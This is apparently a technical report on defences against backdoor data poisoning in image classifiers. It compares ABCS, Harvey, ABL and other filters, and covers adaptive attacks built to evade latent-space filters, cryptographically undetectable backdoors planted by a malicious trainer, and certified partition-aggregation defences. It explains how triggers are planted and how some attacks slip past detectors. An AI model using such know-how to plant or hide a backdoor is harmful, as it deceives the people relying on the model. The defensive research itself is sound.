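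With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Harvey removed at least 98.5% of the poison for each of six attacks, and the ASR was at most 1.2%. For BadNets it also removed about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of the clean data, but accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried keeping the suspects as unlabelled data in the final stage. This took six times as long as ordinary final training. It reduced the ASR slightly but improved accuracy for only one of four attacks.

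### Planting a harmless backdoor

PDB (proactive defensive backdoor) keeps the dataset whole and adds training images that carry the defender's own secret trigger, with each label moved to the next class in the list. When the model is in use, the defender puts the secret trigger on every input and moves the model's answer back by one class. If an attacker submits a frog image with the attacker's patch on it, the image carries both triggers, and the defence works if the defender's trigger has the stronger effect.

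Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor also uses a trigger that the defender knows, but their method trains the model to ignore it. PDB needs its trigger for as long as the model is in use, so anyone who deploys the model must add the trigger and convert the answers correctly. The attacker's backdoor may also still be in the weights.

### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

A coreset is a part of a dataset that is nearly as useful for training as the whole. Researchers usually select coresets to save computing time, and often choose the samples a network is least certain about. This tends to exclude poisoned samples, because the network quickly becomes confident about them. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) uses this tendency in a defence called ABCS.

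**The score.** Existing selection methods weren't reliable enough. On CIFAR-10 with 5% Blend poison, methods that measured uncertainty after a single epoch sometimes chose a nearly clean coreset and sometimes included a lot of poison. Late in training, the network is confident about most clean images too, so the difference almost disappears. ABCS averages the uncertainty over many epochs, which gives each image a cumulative entropy:

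$$\mathrm{CENT}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T_{se}}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{se}}\mathrm{normalize}\left(-\sum_{c=0}^{C-1}p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)\,\log p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)\right)$$

In this formula, $p_{\theta_t}(c\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ for image $x_i$ in epoch $t$. There are $C$ classes and $T_{se}=40$ selection epochs. The expression in the large brackets is the Shannon entropy of the prediction. With ten classes, it is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability, 1.55 if it gives one class 60% and divides the rest evenly, and 0.08 if it gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly. The normalisation rescales each epoch's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which keeps epochs with a wider range of entropies from counting for more.

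Suppose a difficult clean image has normalised entropies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in four epochs, and a poisoned image has 0.6, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.1. Their entropies in the last epoch are the same, so that epoch alone can't separate them, but their averages over all four are 0.53 and 0.20.

**Warm-up and cut-off.** ABCS first trains a network on the whole dataset for ten epochs and uses the results to decide how many images to keep. The cut-off is an average over the ten epochs:

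$$\tau=\frac{\bar H_1+\bar H_2+\dots+\bar H_{10}}{10}$$

Here $\bar H_t$ is the mean normalised entropy, in warm-up epoch $t$, of the images that the network classifies correctly. The size of the coreset is the number of images that score above $\tau$. Including misclassified images in the average would raise the cut-off, because the network tends to be uncertain about them. On Tiny-ImageNet with Blend poison, including them reduced the coreset from 82% of the data to 49%, and accuracy from 61.1% to 38.5%.

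In the selection and unlearning stage, which lasts for the next 40 epochs, ABCS trains the network on the whole dataset in each epoch, makes it partly unlearn the images it is most uncertain about (those with above-average entropy), and then updates every image's score. These images are mostly clean, so unlearning them widens the gap between clean and poisoned images.

Instead of raising the loss as ABL does, ABCS uses label smoothing, which gives the network a fixed but much less confident target. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.9, the target probability is 0.19 for the image's own label and 0.09 for each of the others. The loss also penalises large changes to the weights:

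$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,z,\theta)+\sum_j(\theta_j-\theta_j^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $z$ is the smoothed label, $\theta^*$ denotes the weights before unlearning, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. ABCS also lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its initial value for this step. In tests with WaNet, cumulative entropy alone left poisoned samples in the coreset. Adding the warm-up reduced their number, and unlearning reduced it further.

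After the last selection epoch, ABCS trains a new network from scratch for 200 epochs on the images with the highest scores. Any damage from unlearning therefore stays in the selection network, which the defender discards. In ABL, the defender uses the network that went through unlearning.

On CIFAR-10, the coresets contained between 54% and 58% of the images. The paper defines this share in one place as a fraction of the clean data and in another as a fraction of the whole dataset, but at a poisoning rate of 5% the two differ by only about three percentage points. For five of the eight attacks, at most 0.01% of the coreset was poisoned. The highest figure was 0.54%, for the A-Blend attack, where about 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images remained in the coreset.

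In a talk about the method, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a deliberately imprecise division is more robust, because a defender who tries to recover every clean image has to make many uncertain decisions, each of which may let in poisoned images. ABCS can leave out thousands of easy clean images because the network learns nearly as much from the remaining ones. This depends on the dataset containing redundant images. When ABCS started with a coreset containing half of CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by one to two percentage points.

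### The 2026 comparison

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with five other defences that don't need a clean reference set. They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, running each experiment with five random seeds. Most attacks poisoned 5% of the dataset. CL poisoned half of the target class, which is the same number of images.

Six of the attacks are on the earlier list: BadNets, Blend, CL, Dynamic, WaNet and ISSBA. The seventh, LF (low frequency), adds a smooth pattern. The eighth, A-Blend, is a version of Blend that Qi and colleagues designed to make poisoned and clean representations harder to separate. It puts only randomly chosen pieces of the trigger in each poisoned training image.

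The first three columns of figures are for poisoned data, averaged over the eight attacks except where the table gives the worst one. The last column is for unpoisoned data.

| Defence | Accuracy | ASR | ASR for the worst attack | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.4% | 95–100% | – | 94.6% |
| ABL | 88.6% | 25.6% | 62.4% (A-Blend) | 83.4% |
| DBD | 92.5% | 28.7% | 99.8% (Dynamic) | 92.3% |
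| CBD | 90.4% | 43.9% | 83.1% (ISSBA) | 92.9% |
| V&B | 93.9% | 21.5% | 96.0% (A-Blend) | 94.2% |
| Harvey | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% (A-Blend) | 93.8% |
| ABCS | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% (A-Blend) | 94.8% |

ABCS's advantage over Harvey comes almost entirely from LF and A-Blend, the two attacks that defeated Harvey. Across the other six attacks, the average ASR was 1.3% for Harvey and 1.0% for ABCS. The same researchers had developed Harvey earlier, and their 2025 tests included neither LF nor A-Blend.

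For some methods, ASR also varied widely between seeds. Against LF, ABL's ASR averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 51 percentage points, which is consistent with the backdoor surviving almost intact in two runs and almost disappearing in three. Harvey's results against LF were similar, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 51 points. ABL's results also varied greatly against WaNet (mean 60%, standard deviation 49 points) and Blend (mean 35%, standard deviation 38 points). The standard deviation for ABCS was never more than 1.6 points.

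A single model trained with ABL or Harvey will therefore probably have either a working backdoor or almost none, rather than one that works 40% of the time.

ABL's 83.4% accuracy on unpoisoned data is about eight points lower than the same researchers measured in 2024, which adds to the uncertainty about how much the method lowers accuracy.

The differences were larger on GTSRB, where the average ASR was 57.6% for ABL, 65.2% for V&B, 25.6% for Harvey and about 1.4% for ABCS. V&B uses entropy thresholds chosen for CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, which may not suit traffic signs. Networks learn many clean signs quickly, which makes these images harder to separate from poisoned ones by confidence. ABCS adjusted by keeping a smaller coreset, 33% of the data in the Blend test.

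On Tiny-ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger used a larger network, ResNet-34, and three seeds. They left out the CL attack because it didn't work on this dataset. Over the seven remaining attacks, ABL's average ASR was 24.4%, but its accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 61.4% without a defence. DBD's average ASR was 98.5%. ABCS kept the ASR at or below 0.5% against six of the attacks. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the undefended network's for five of those six, and 3.3 points lower for the sixth, ISSBA. On unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 62.2% without a defence, 61.2% with ABCS, 60.9% with Harvey and 37.5% with ABL.

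ABCS also worked with three other types of image network on CIFAR-10, where the highest ASR was 9.0%. ASR stayed below 5% at a poisoning rate of 1%, the lowest rate tested across attacks. On short movie reviews, a trigger made from an unusual sentence structure still worked 12.7% of the time.

Zhao and Wressnegger were testing their own method, which is the main reason for caution. They ran the other defences at default settings, except that they chose the length of CBD's first stage by accuracy. ABL's defaults may not suit ResNet-18 because its developers used a smaller network, but V&B and ASD use ResNet-18 by default. The ABL runs also used five epochs of unlearning instead of the original 20. ABCS itself used one value of $\gamma$ for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and another for Tiny-ImageNet, so a defender with a different dataset would have to choose a value.

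### What other tests found

Results for the same defence can vary widely between papers. The next table gives the ASR after ABL and DBD in four papers, all using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Gao and colleagues, 5% poison | Zhu and colleagues, 10% | Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), 10% | Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, Blend | 1.6% | 31.5% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
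| ABL, WaNet | 2.2% | 19.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| ABL, Dynamic | 5.1% | 94.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| DBD, Blend | 0.7% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| DBD, WaNet | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| DBD, Dynamic | 100% | 17.6% | 83.2% | 99.8% |

Results differ between papers even at the same poisoning rate. At 10% poison, the Dynamic attack's ASR after ABL was 94.2% in one paper and 6.3% in another, while Blend's ASR after DBD was 3.8% and 99.9%, respectively. Differences in triggers, training settings and random seeds probably all contribute.

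ABL's ASR is low in Gao and colleagues' column partly because they searched for its best settings for each attack. Across the five attacks in both their paper and the 2026 comparison, ABL's ASR averaged 2.3% with tuning and 20.0% at default settings. A defender can't tune for a low ASR without the trigger, so the default results are closer to what ABL would achieve in practice. Even with tuning, ABL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged only 88.7%.

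Abad and colleagues, who didn't develop these methods, tested ABL, CBD, PDB, spectral signatures and other defences at default settings on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They didn't test DBD, ASD, V&B, Harvey or ABCS. On MNIST, PDB was one of the best defences, with an accuracy of about 99% and an ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, its average ASR was between 21% and 37%, depending on the poisoning rate, and CBD's was between 13% and 46%. With spectral signatures, the ASR rose from 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%.

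ABL's accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 was 79.9%, higher than PDB's 71.6% and CBD's 44.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the large losses in the 2026 comparison. But ABL's accuracy fell as the poisoning rate rose, reaching 17.9% when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

None of the four worked well on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images. ABL's accuracy collapsed, and PDB didn't finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half the defences, so the instability in the 2026 comparison isn't unique to that study.

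### Choosing a procedure

ASD is an option for a defender who has about ten reliably clean images per class. In the 2026 paper's separate test, ASD had an average ASR of 8.8% over the eight CIFAR-10 attacks, lower than any of the five older defences that need no clean images. But ABCS did better without clean images, and the A-Blend attack still succeeded 35% of the time against ASD. Having clean images is therefore not a strong reason to choose ASD, especially if some of them might be poisoned.

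In the 2025 Harvey paper, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 0.52 hours, ABL 0.56, CBD 0.60, Harvey 0.95 and DBD 19.25. In the 2026 paper, ABCS took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times as long on GTSRB and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. The ratio depends on the size of the coreset because most of the time goes into the final training. DBD took 12 to 39 times as long as ordinary training on the same three datasets, which is hard to justify given its failures.

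ABCS and Harvey are good starting points for a defender who needs to keep the accuracy loss to about one percentage point or less. V&B is also accurate on CIFAR-10, but it lost almost six points on unpoisoned GTSRB. ABL takes little compute, but its accuracy loss is unpredictable. If the dataset is small and has few redundant images, discarding part of it may reduce accuracy more than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

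Judging by the published results, ABCS is the best first choice for a defender with no clean images. Before relying on it, the defender can plant a trigger in a copy of the dataset, run the defence with several seeds and measure the ASR. This test can show whether the default settings work on the defender's own data, though the defence may still fail against a different trigger. Each trial takes about as long as an ordinary training run.

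## When the assumptions behind these defences fail

Testing a defence with a planted trigger shows only how it handles similar attacks. Every defence assumes something about the poison, and the next attack may not fit that assumption. The table lists the main assumptions and what a defender might notice if one were false.

| Assumption | Defences that depend on it | What breaks it | What the defender might notice |
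|---|---|---|---|
| within a class, poisoned and clean samples have separable representations | activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | poisoned samples that lie among the clean ones | the removed images share no visible pattern |
| networks learn the trigger faster than ordinary content | ABL, V&B, Harvey, ABCS | a trigger that is rare or hard to learn | the suspects are mostly typical, easy images, and unlearning them lowers accuracy |
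| all the poisoned samples have the same label | ABL's unlearning, SPECTRE's choice of class | an attack with several target classes | the suspects have several labels, or several classes score almost equally high |
| the poisoning rate stays below some limit | spectral signatures, SPECTRE | more poison than the defender allowed for | a second round of filtering finds more images with the same pattern |

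None of these signs is conclusive. If the removed images share no pattern, the filter may have missed the poison, or the dataset may have contained none.

ABL's effectiveness can depend heavily on the attack. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 with the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. The average ASR after ABL was between 3% and 14% for BadNets, Blend, Trojan and CL, but 96% for Dynamic and almost 100% for ISSBA. For SIG it was 29%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points over three runs. The low poisoning rates may partly explain these results, because networks tend to learn rarer triggers more slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger also note that some attacks are harder to learn than others.

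### Why every defence has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can do without assumptions. Mądry, who helped to develop spectral signatures, is one of them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Methods that look for outliers need to know what clean data looks like. The guarantees in robust statistics usually assume a particular kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
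2. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats when they had a hat added.
3. A trigger can exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, other researchers found that adding antlers to an image makes networks more likely to classify it as a deer.

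The data alone can't show whether somebody planted a pattern. For example, two identical datasets could have hats on some of the cats, added by an attacker in one and by the cats' owners in the other. A procedure that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

This rules out a universal detector, but a detector can still be useful. Few natural datasets contain 500 photos of different objects that all have the same coloured square in the corner and the label "airplane", so a defender who treats such a pattern as an attack will rarely be wrong. Outside knowledge also helps against dirty-label attacks, because anyone who can recognise a frog can see that a picture of one shouldn't be labelled "airplane".

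A defender might not care who added the hats, as long as nobody can use one to control the model, but must then decide which associations the model should keep. Antlers are good evidence that an animal is a deer, and a model that didn't use them would classify animals less accurately.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several kinds of defence and, for each assumption, an attack that would break it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so using a hat as the trigger would break that assumption. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), a filter by Jin and colleagues, assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't help a network classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can break this assumption, because a correctly labelled image of an airplane still helps the network recognise clean airplanes, even with a trigger patch added.

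### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears, a hat or a patch. It is strong if adding one more training image with the feature greatly changes how the network treats other images that have it.

To measure this, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other images with that feature are in the training set. The output is the margin by which the network favours the image's label over the other classes. The strength of the feature is then

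$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If a backdoor works, $g_\phi$ must be low when the training set contains no triggered images and high when it contains all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, at a particular point in this range, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. They argue that a stronger feature would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and there would be no basis for a defence to single out the trigger.

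The detection method has four steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each training image, fit a linear model that predicts the networks' output on that image from which other images were in the training set. This is called a datamodel, and its weights estimate how much each of the other images helps.
3. Search for a group of images that help one another much more than the rest of the dataset helps them.
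4. Remove the images that appear most often in the groups found, and retrain.

For a group $G$ of $p$ images in a dataset of $n$, the third step uses the estimate

$$\mathrm{strength}(G) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G} w_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G} w_{ij}\right)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the estimated effect of image $j$ on the output for image $i$. Suppose that adding a patched photo raises the margin on another patched photo by 0.020 on average, while adding an unpatched photo raises it by 0.001. The patched photos then score 0.019 as a group. If ordinary frogs raise the margin on one another by 0.004, and other images don't affect them, they score only 0.004.

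Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the single best group if the datamodels are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature. But finding the best group exactly would take too long and would require knowing how many images are poisoned. They instead tried several group sizes and ran an approximate search 1,000 times for each, which the proof doesn't cover.

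The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks and defines poisoning rates as shares of the training set. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger added, so a high figure means the trigger no longer works.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirty-label, experiment 1 | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
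| dirty-label, experiment 2 | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| dirty-label, experiment 3 | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| dirty-label, experiment 4 | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| clean-label, patch only | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| clean-label, patch only | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

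The strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks. But ISPL did slightly better against the first six and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method. Few defenders could justify training 100,000 networks for a clear advantage against only one attack, the last in the table.

The assumption failed in experiment 2. Each network's random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so the backdoor already worked fully. Adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training each network on 30% of the data instead of half. They found the problem by checking the strengths against a list of the poisoned images, and a defender doesn't have that list.

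The assumption could also fail if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional photo quickly improves the network's accuracy on that breed. The method might then remove the dog photos instead of the poisoned images. An unpoisoned dataset also has a strongest feature, so a defender who always removes the top 10% of images, as Khaddaj and colleagues did in most of their tests, would probably lose some of the most useful examples.

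### Attacks designed to avoid latent separation

Some attacks that change only the data are designed to make the representations of poisoned and clean samples inseparable. Qi and colleagues tested two of them, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images each. SPECTRE removed between 96% and 100% of the poison from six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% from Adap-Blend and none from Adap-Patch.

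After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 7.7% for the ordinary attacks, but 69% for Adap-Blend and 95% for Adap-Patch. Among the other filters, spectral signatures removed 13% and 10% of the poison from the two adaptive attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn, a statistical filter from Tang and colleagues, removed none.

Qi and colleagues also used a silhouette score to measure how well the poisoned and clean representations separated. It was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks, but only 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch. They could compute these scores because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender can only score the clusters an algorithm finds, and a clean class would probably also produce a low score.

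The results depend on the setup. Both attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach*, from the same group, SPECTRE was run with a larger network and found 90% of the Adap-Blend poison and 78% of the Adap-Patch poison on CIFAR-10. It found none of either on GTSRB, perhaps because it filtered the wrong class, as it probably did against several ordinary attacks on that dataset. Spectral signatures found 43% and 65% of the adaptive poison on GTSRB.

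A defence can also avoid relying on latent separation. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* proposes confusion training, which continues to train a backdoored network on the suspect data while training it on a small clean reference set with random wrong labels. The wrong labels stop the network from learning what frogs or airplanes look like, and they keep changing so that it can't memorise them. They don't interfere with its response to the trigger, because the clean images don't contain it. If the network still predicts the label an image has in the suspect data, the image is probably poisoned.

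Confusion training found between 94% and 98% of the poisoned images from the two adaptive attacks on both datasets, and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. It assumes that a network can learn the trigger without learning the image's other features, and that the reference set is clean. ABCS, which needs no such set, also worked well against Adap-Blend, the attack called A-Blend in the 2026 comparison.

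### When filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that finding the poison and training a clean model are nearly equivalent tasks in a simplified setting. The setting has two classes, and the attacker adds patched examples with the wrong label. The patch never changes an example's true class. The learner can represent the true classifier and knows in advance which patches the attacker might use.

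Manoj and Blum show that a backdoor attack can succeed only if the learner has spare capacity, meaning that it can classify all ordinary examples correctly and still give examples with the trigger whatever label the attacker wants. For example, if the data lies on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, a linear classifier needs only the two directions within the sheet, so an attacker can use the third for a trigger. They also give a case in which the data fills the space and a linear classifier has no spare capacity, so no backdoor can work.

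The number of poisoned examples in their attack depends on the complexity of the learner's models and doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so a low poisoning rate is little evidence that a very large dataset is safe. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues needing to poison only a tiny share of the photos in their face-recognition dataset.

The equivalence concerns robust loss, which is the error when every example carries the worst patch the attacker could have used. Manoj and Blum compare two tasks:

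- **Filtering:** remove enough poisoned examples that minimising robust loss on the rest gives a classifier that resists every allowed patch.
- **Robust learning:** produce such a classifier by any method.

If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a filter that keeps nearly all the clean data and leaves a set on which low robust loss is achievable is enough for robust learning. Conversely, a robust learner can serve as a filter if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and the learner can tolerate twice the actual rate. The second result is intuitive for dirty-label attacks. A classifier that ignores patches will classify a patched frog as a frog, and the mismatch with the label "airplane" exposes the poisoned example.

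ABL succeeded against BadNets after finding only a tenth of the poisoned examples. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, because ABL weakens one trigger and doesn't guarantee resistance to every allowed patch. If ABL works, the resulting network could probably help find the other nine tenths, since its predictions would differ from their labels.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, with enough data, a learner that can minimise robust loss will either obtain a robust classifier or discover that the training set is corrupted. In their tests on MNIST, robust loss on the training data rose with the share of poisoned examples, as the theory predicts.

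None of these theorems applies directly to deep networks. Minimising robust loss exactly may be computationally infeasible, and a real defender doesn't know which patches to consider. In Zhao and Wressnegger's 2024 experiments, for example, adversarial training alone didn't stop BadNets, because a visible patch is much larger than the small pixel changes the network was trained to resist. The theorems also don't cover clean-label attacks.

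### Undetectable backdoors from a malicious trainer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays somebody else to train a model. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that the customer can't detect, under standard assumptions from cryptography. There are two versions of the result:

- The first works for any classifier but protects the backdoor only from a customer who submits inputs and reads the answers. It uses digital signatures, so that only somebody with a secret key can activate the backdoor. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.
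- The second hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the training data and all the model's weights. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with its random numbers. The proof covers random Fourier features, an older and simpler learning method, and a type of network with one hidden layer. It does not cover the deep networks in this report's experiments.

In both results, the attacker runs the training or changes the model, so neither applies to an attacker who only poisons data. They also don't cover the case where the defender trains the model and generates the random numbers.

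The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because spectral methods can find them. The adaptive attacks weaken this argument, since they evade spectral methods by changing only the data. But evading the known filters is much easier than evading every efficient algorithm. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove this difference completely.

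### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, they pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and use it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with different values of $u$ and taking the most common answer therefore gives the right sum almost every time, without anyone needing to know which inputs cause the errors.

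The same approach works when the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for an input $x^*$, the defender chooses two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point is individually uniform over the input space, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will usually be correct at both. A backdoor at $x^*$ has no effect because the defender never queries the model there.

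The method guarantees that the defender gets nearly the same answer from any sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, so it also covers models trained on poisoned data. But some versions need correctly labelled samples from the real population, and a poisoned training set may not provide them.

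The main limit is the assumption that the correct label is a simple linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody knows of such a function that turns the pixels of a photo into the label "frog", so the results don't currently protect deep image classifiers. The basic linear method can also magnify errors in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Goldwasser and colleagues show that secure backdoor removal is impossible without some assumption about the data, which agrees with what Khaddaj and colleagues argue more broadly.

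### Certified training on partitions

Of the approaches covered here, only partitioning has a guarantee that covers data poisoning in deep networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the dataset into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an added sample can change only one network's vote.

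For an input $x$, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change as long as the number of samples added or removed is at most

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes, and 0 otherwise, because the earlier class wins a tie. Suppose that 30 of 50 networks vote "frog", 10 vote "airplane", and the rest divide their votes among other classes. Airplane comes before frog, so the certificate is (30 − 11)/2, rounded down to 9. Nine poisoned samples could change the vote to 21–19 at worst, but a tenth sample could make it 20–20, and "airplane" would win.

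A defender can compute this certificate from networks trained on the suspect data. If the certificate is nine and the attacker added at most nine samples, networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. Changing a sample counts as removing one and adding another, so a certificate of nine covers only four altered samples.

Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained without poisoned data. The certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

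The next table shows the main results. The median certificate is the number of samples that can be added or removed while the method still guarantees a correct answer for half the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
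| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

More parts allow larger certificates in principle, since the limit is half the number of parts. But each network then has less data and is less accurate, so the votes are closer. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each network trains on about 1,000 images. The resulting certificate of 9 is far below the roughly 75 poisoned images that Turner and colleagues needed for BadNets, and the loss of accuracy is larger than most defenders would accept. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the loss to features that matter for accuracy but appear in only a few training images.

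Computing time is less of a problem. Wang and Feizi trained smaller networks on the parts of a low-resolution ImageNet with 1.28 million training images. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network, but classifying the test images took up to eight times as long. With 16 parts, however, no certificate can exceed 8.

Later work has improved the certificates only modestly. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the top two classes, which requires no extra training and raised the share of test images with a certified correct answer by up to 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on MNIST.

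Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, obtain a larger improvement against attackers who change only labels. Earlier certificates assume that one wrong label can always change a network's vote, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many it would take, using a mathematical model of extremely wide networks. In one CIFAR-10 test, splitting the training data into ten parts certified 26.5% more label changes than the older method did with 1,000 parts. But a backdoor attacker also changes the images, so this certificate doesn't cover a planted trigger.

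Defences may have little room for improvement without better learning algorithms. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate, based on how much clean data a learner needs. If the conjecture is true, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible result when it uses the most data-efficient learner. Much larger certificates would then require networks that learn from far fewer examples.

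## What detection scores and purification scores measure

A defender can compute a partition certificate without knowing the trigger. To evaluate most other defences, researchers plant a backdoor themselves and use their knowledge of it to score the result. They choose from many scores, with no standard set. Abad and colleagues found an ASR reported for about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. Some of these defences are detectors, which return no model and so have no clean accuracy to report. Two papers may also use the same name for different measurements.

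### Scores for detectors

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag the items above a threshold. Suppose two poisoned images score 9 and 6, four clean images score 7, 4, 3 and 1, and the threshold is 5. The detector flags three images. It catches both poisoned ones, so its true positive rate is 100%. It also flags one of the four clean ones, so its false positive rate is 25%. Two of the three flagged images are poisoned, so its precision is 67%.

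The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no chosen threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the share of pairs of one poisoned and one clean image in which the poisoned image scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Here there are eight pairs, and the poisoned image scores higher in all but the one where it scores 6 and the clean image scores 7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5.

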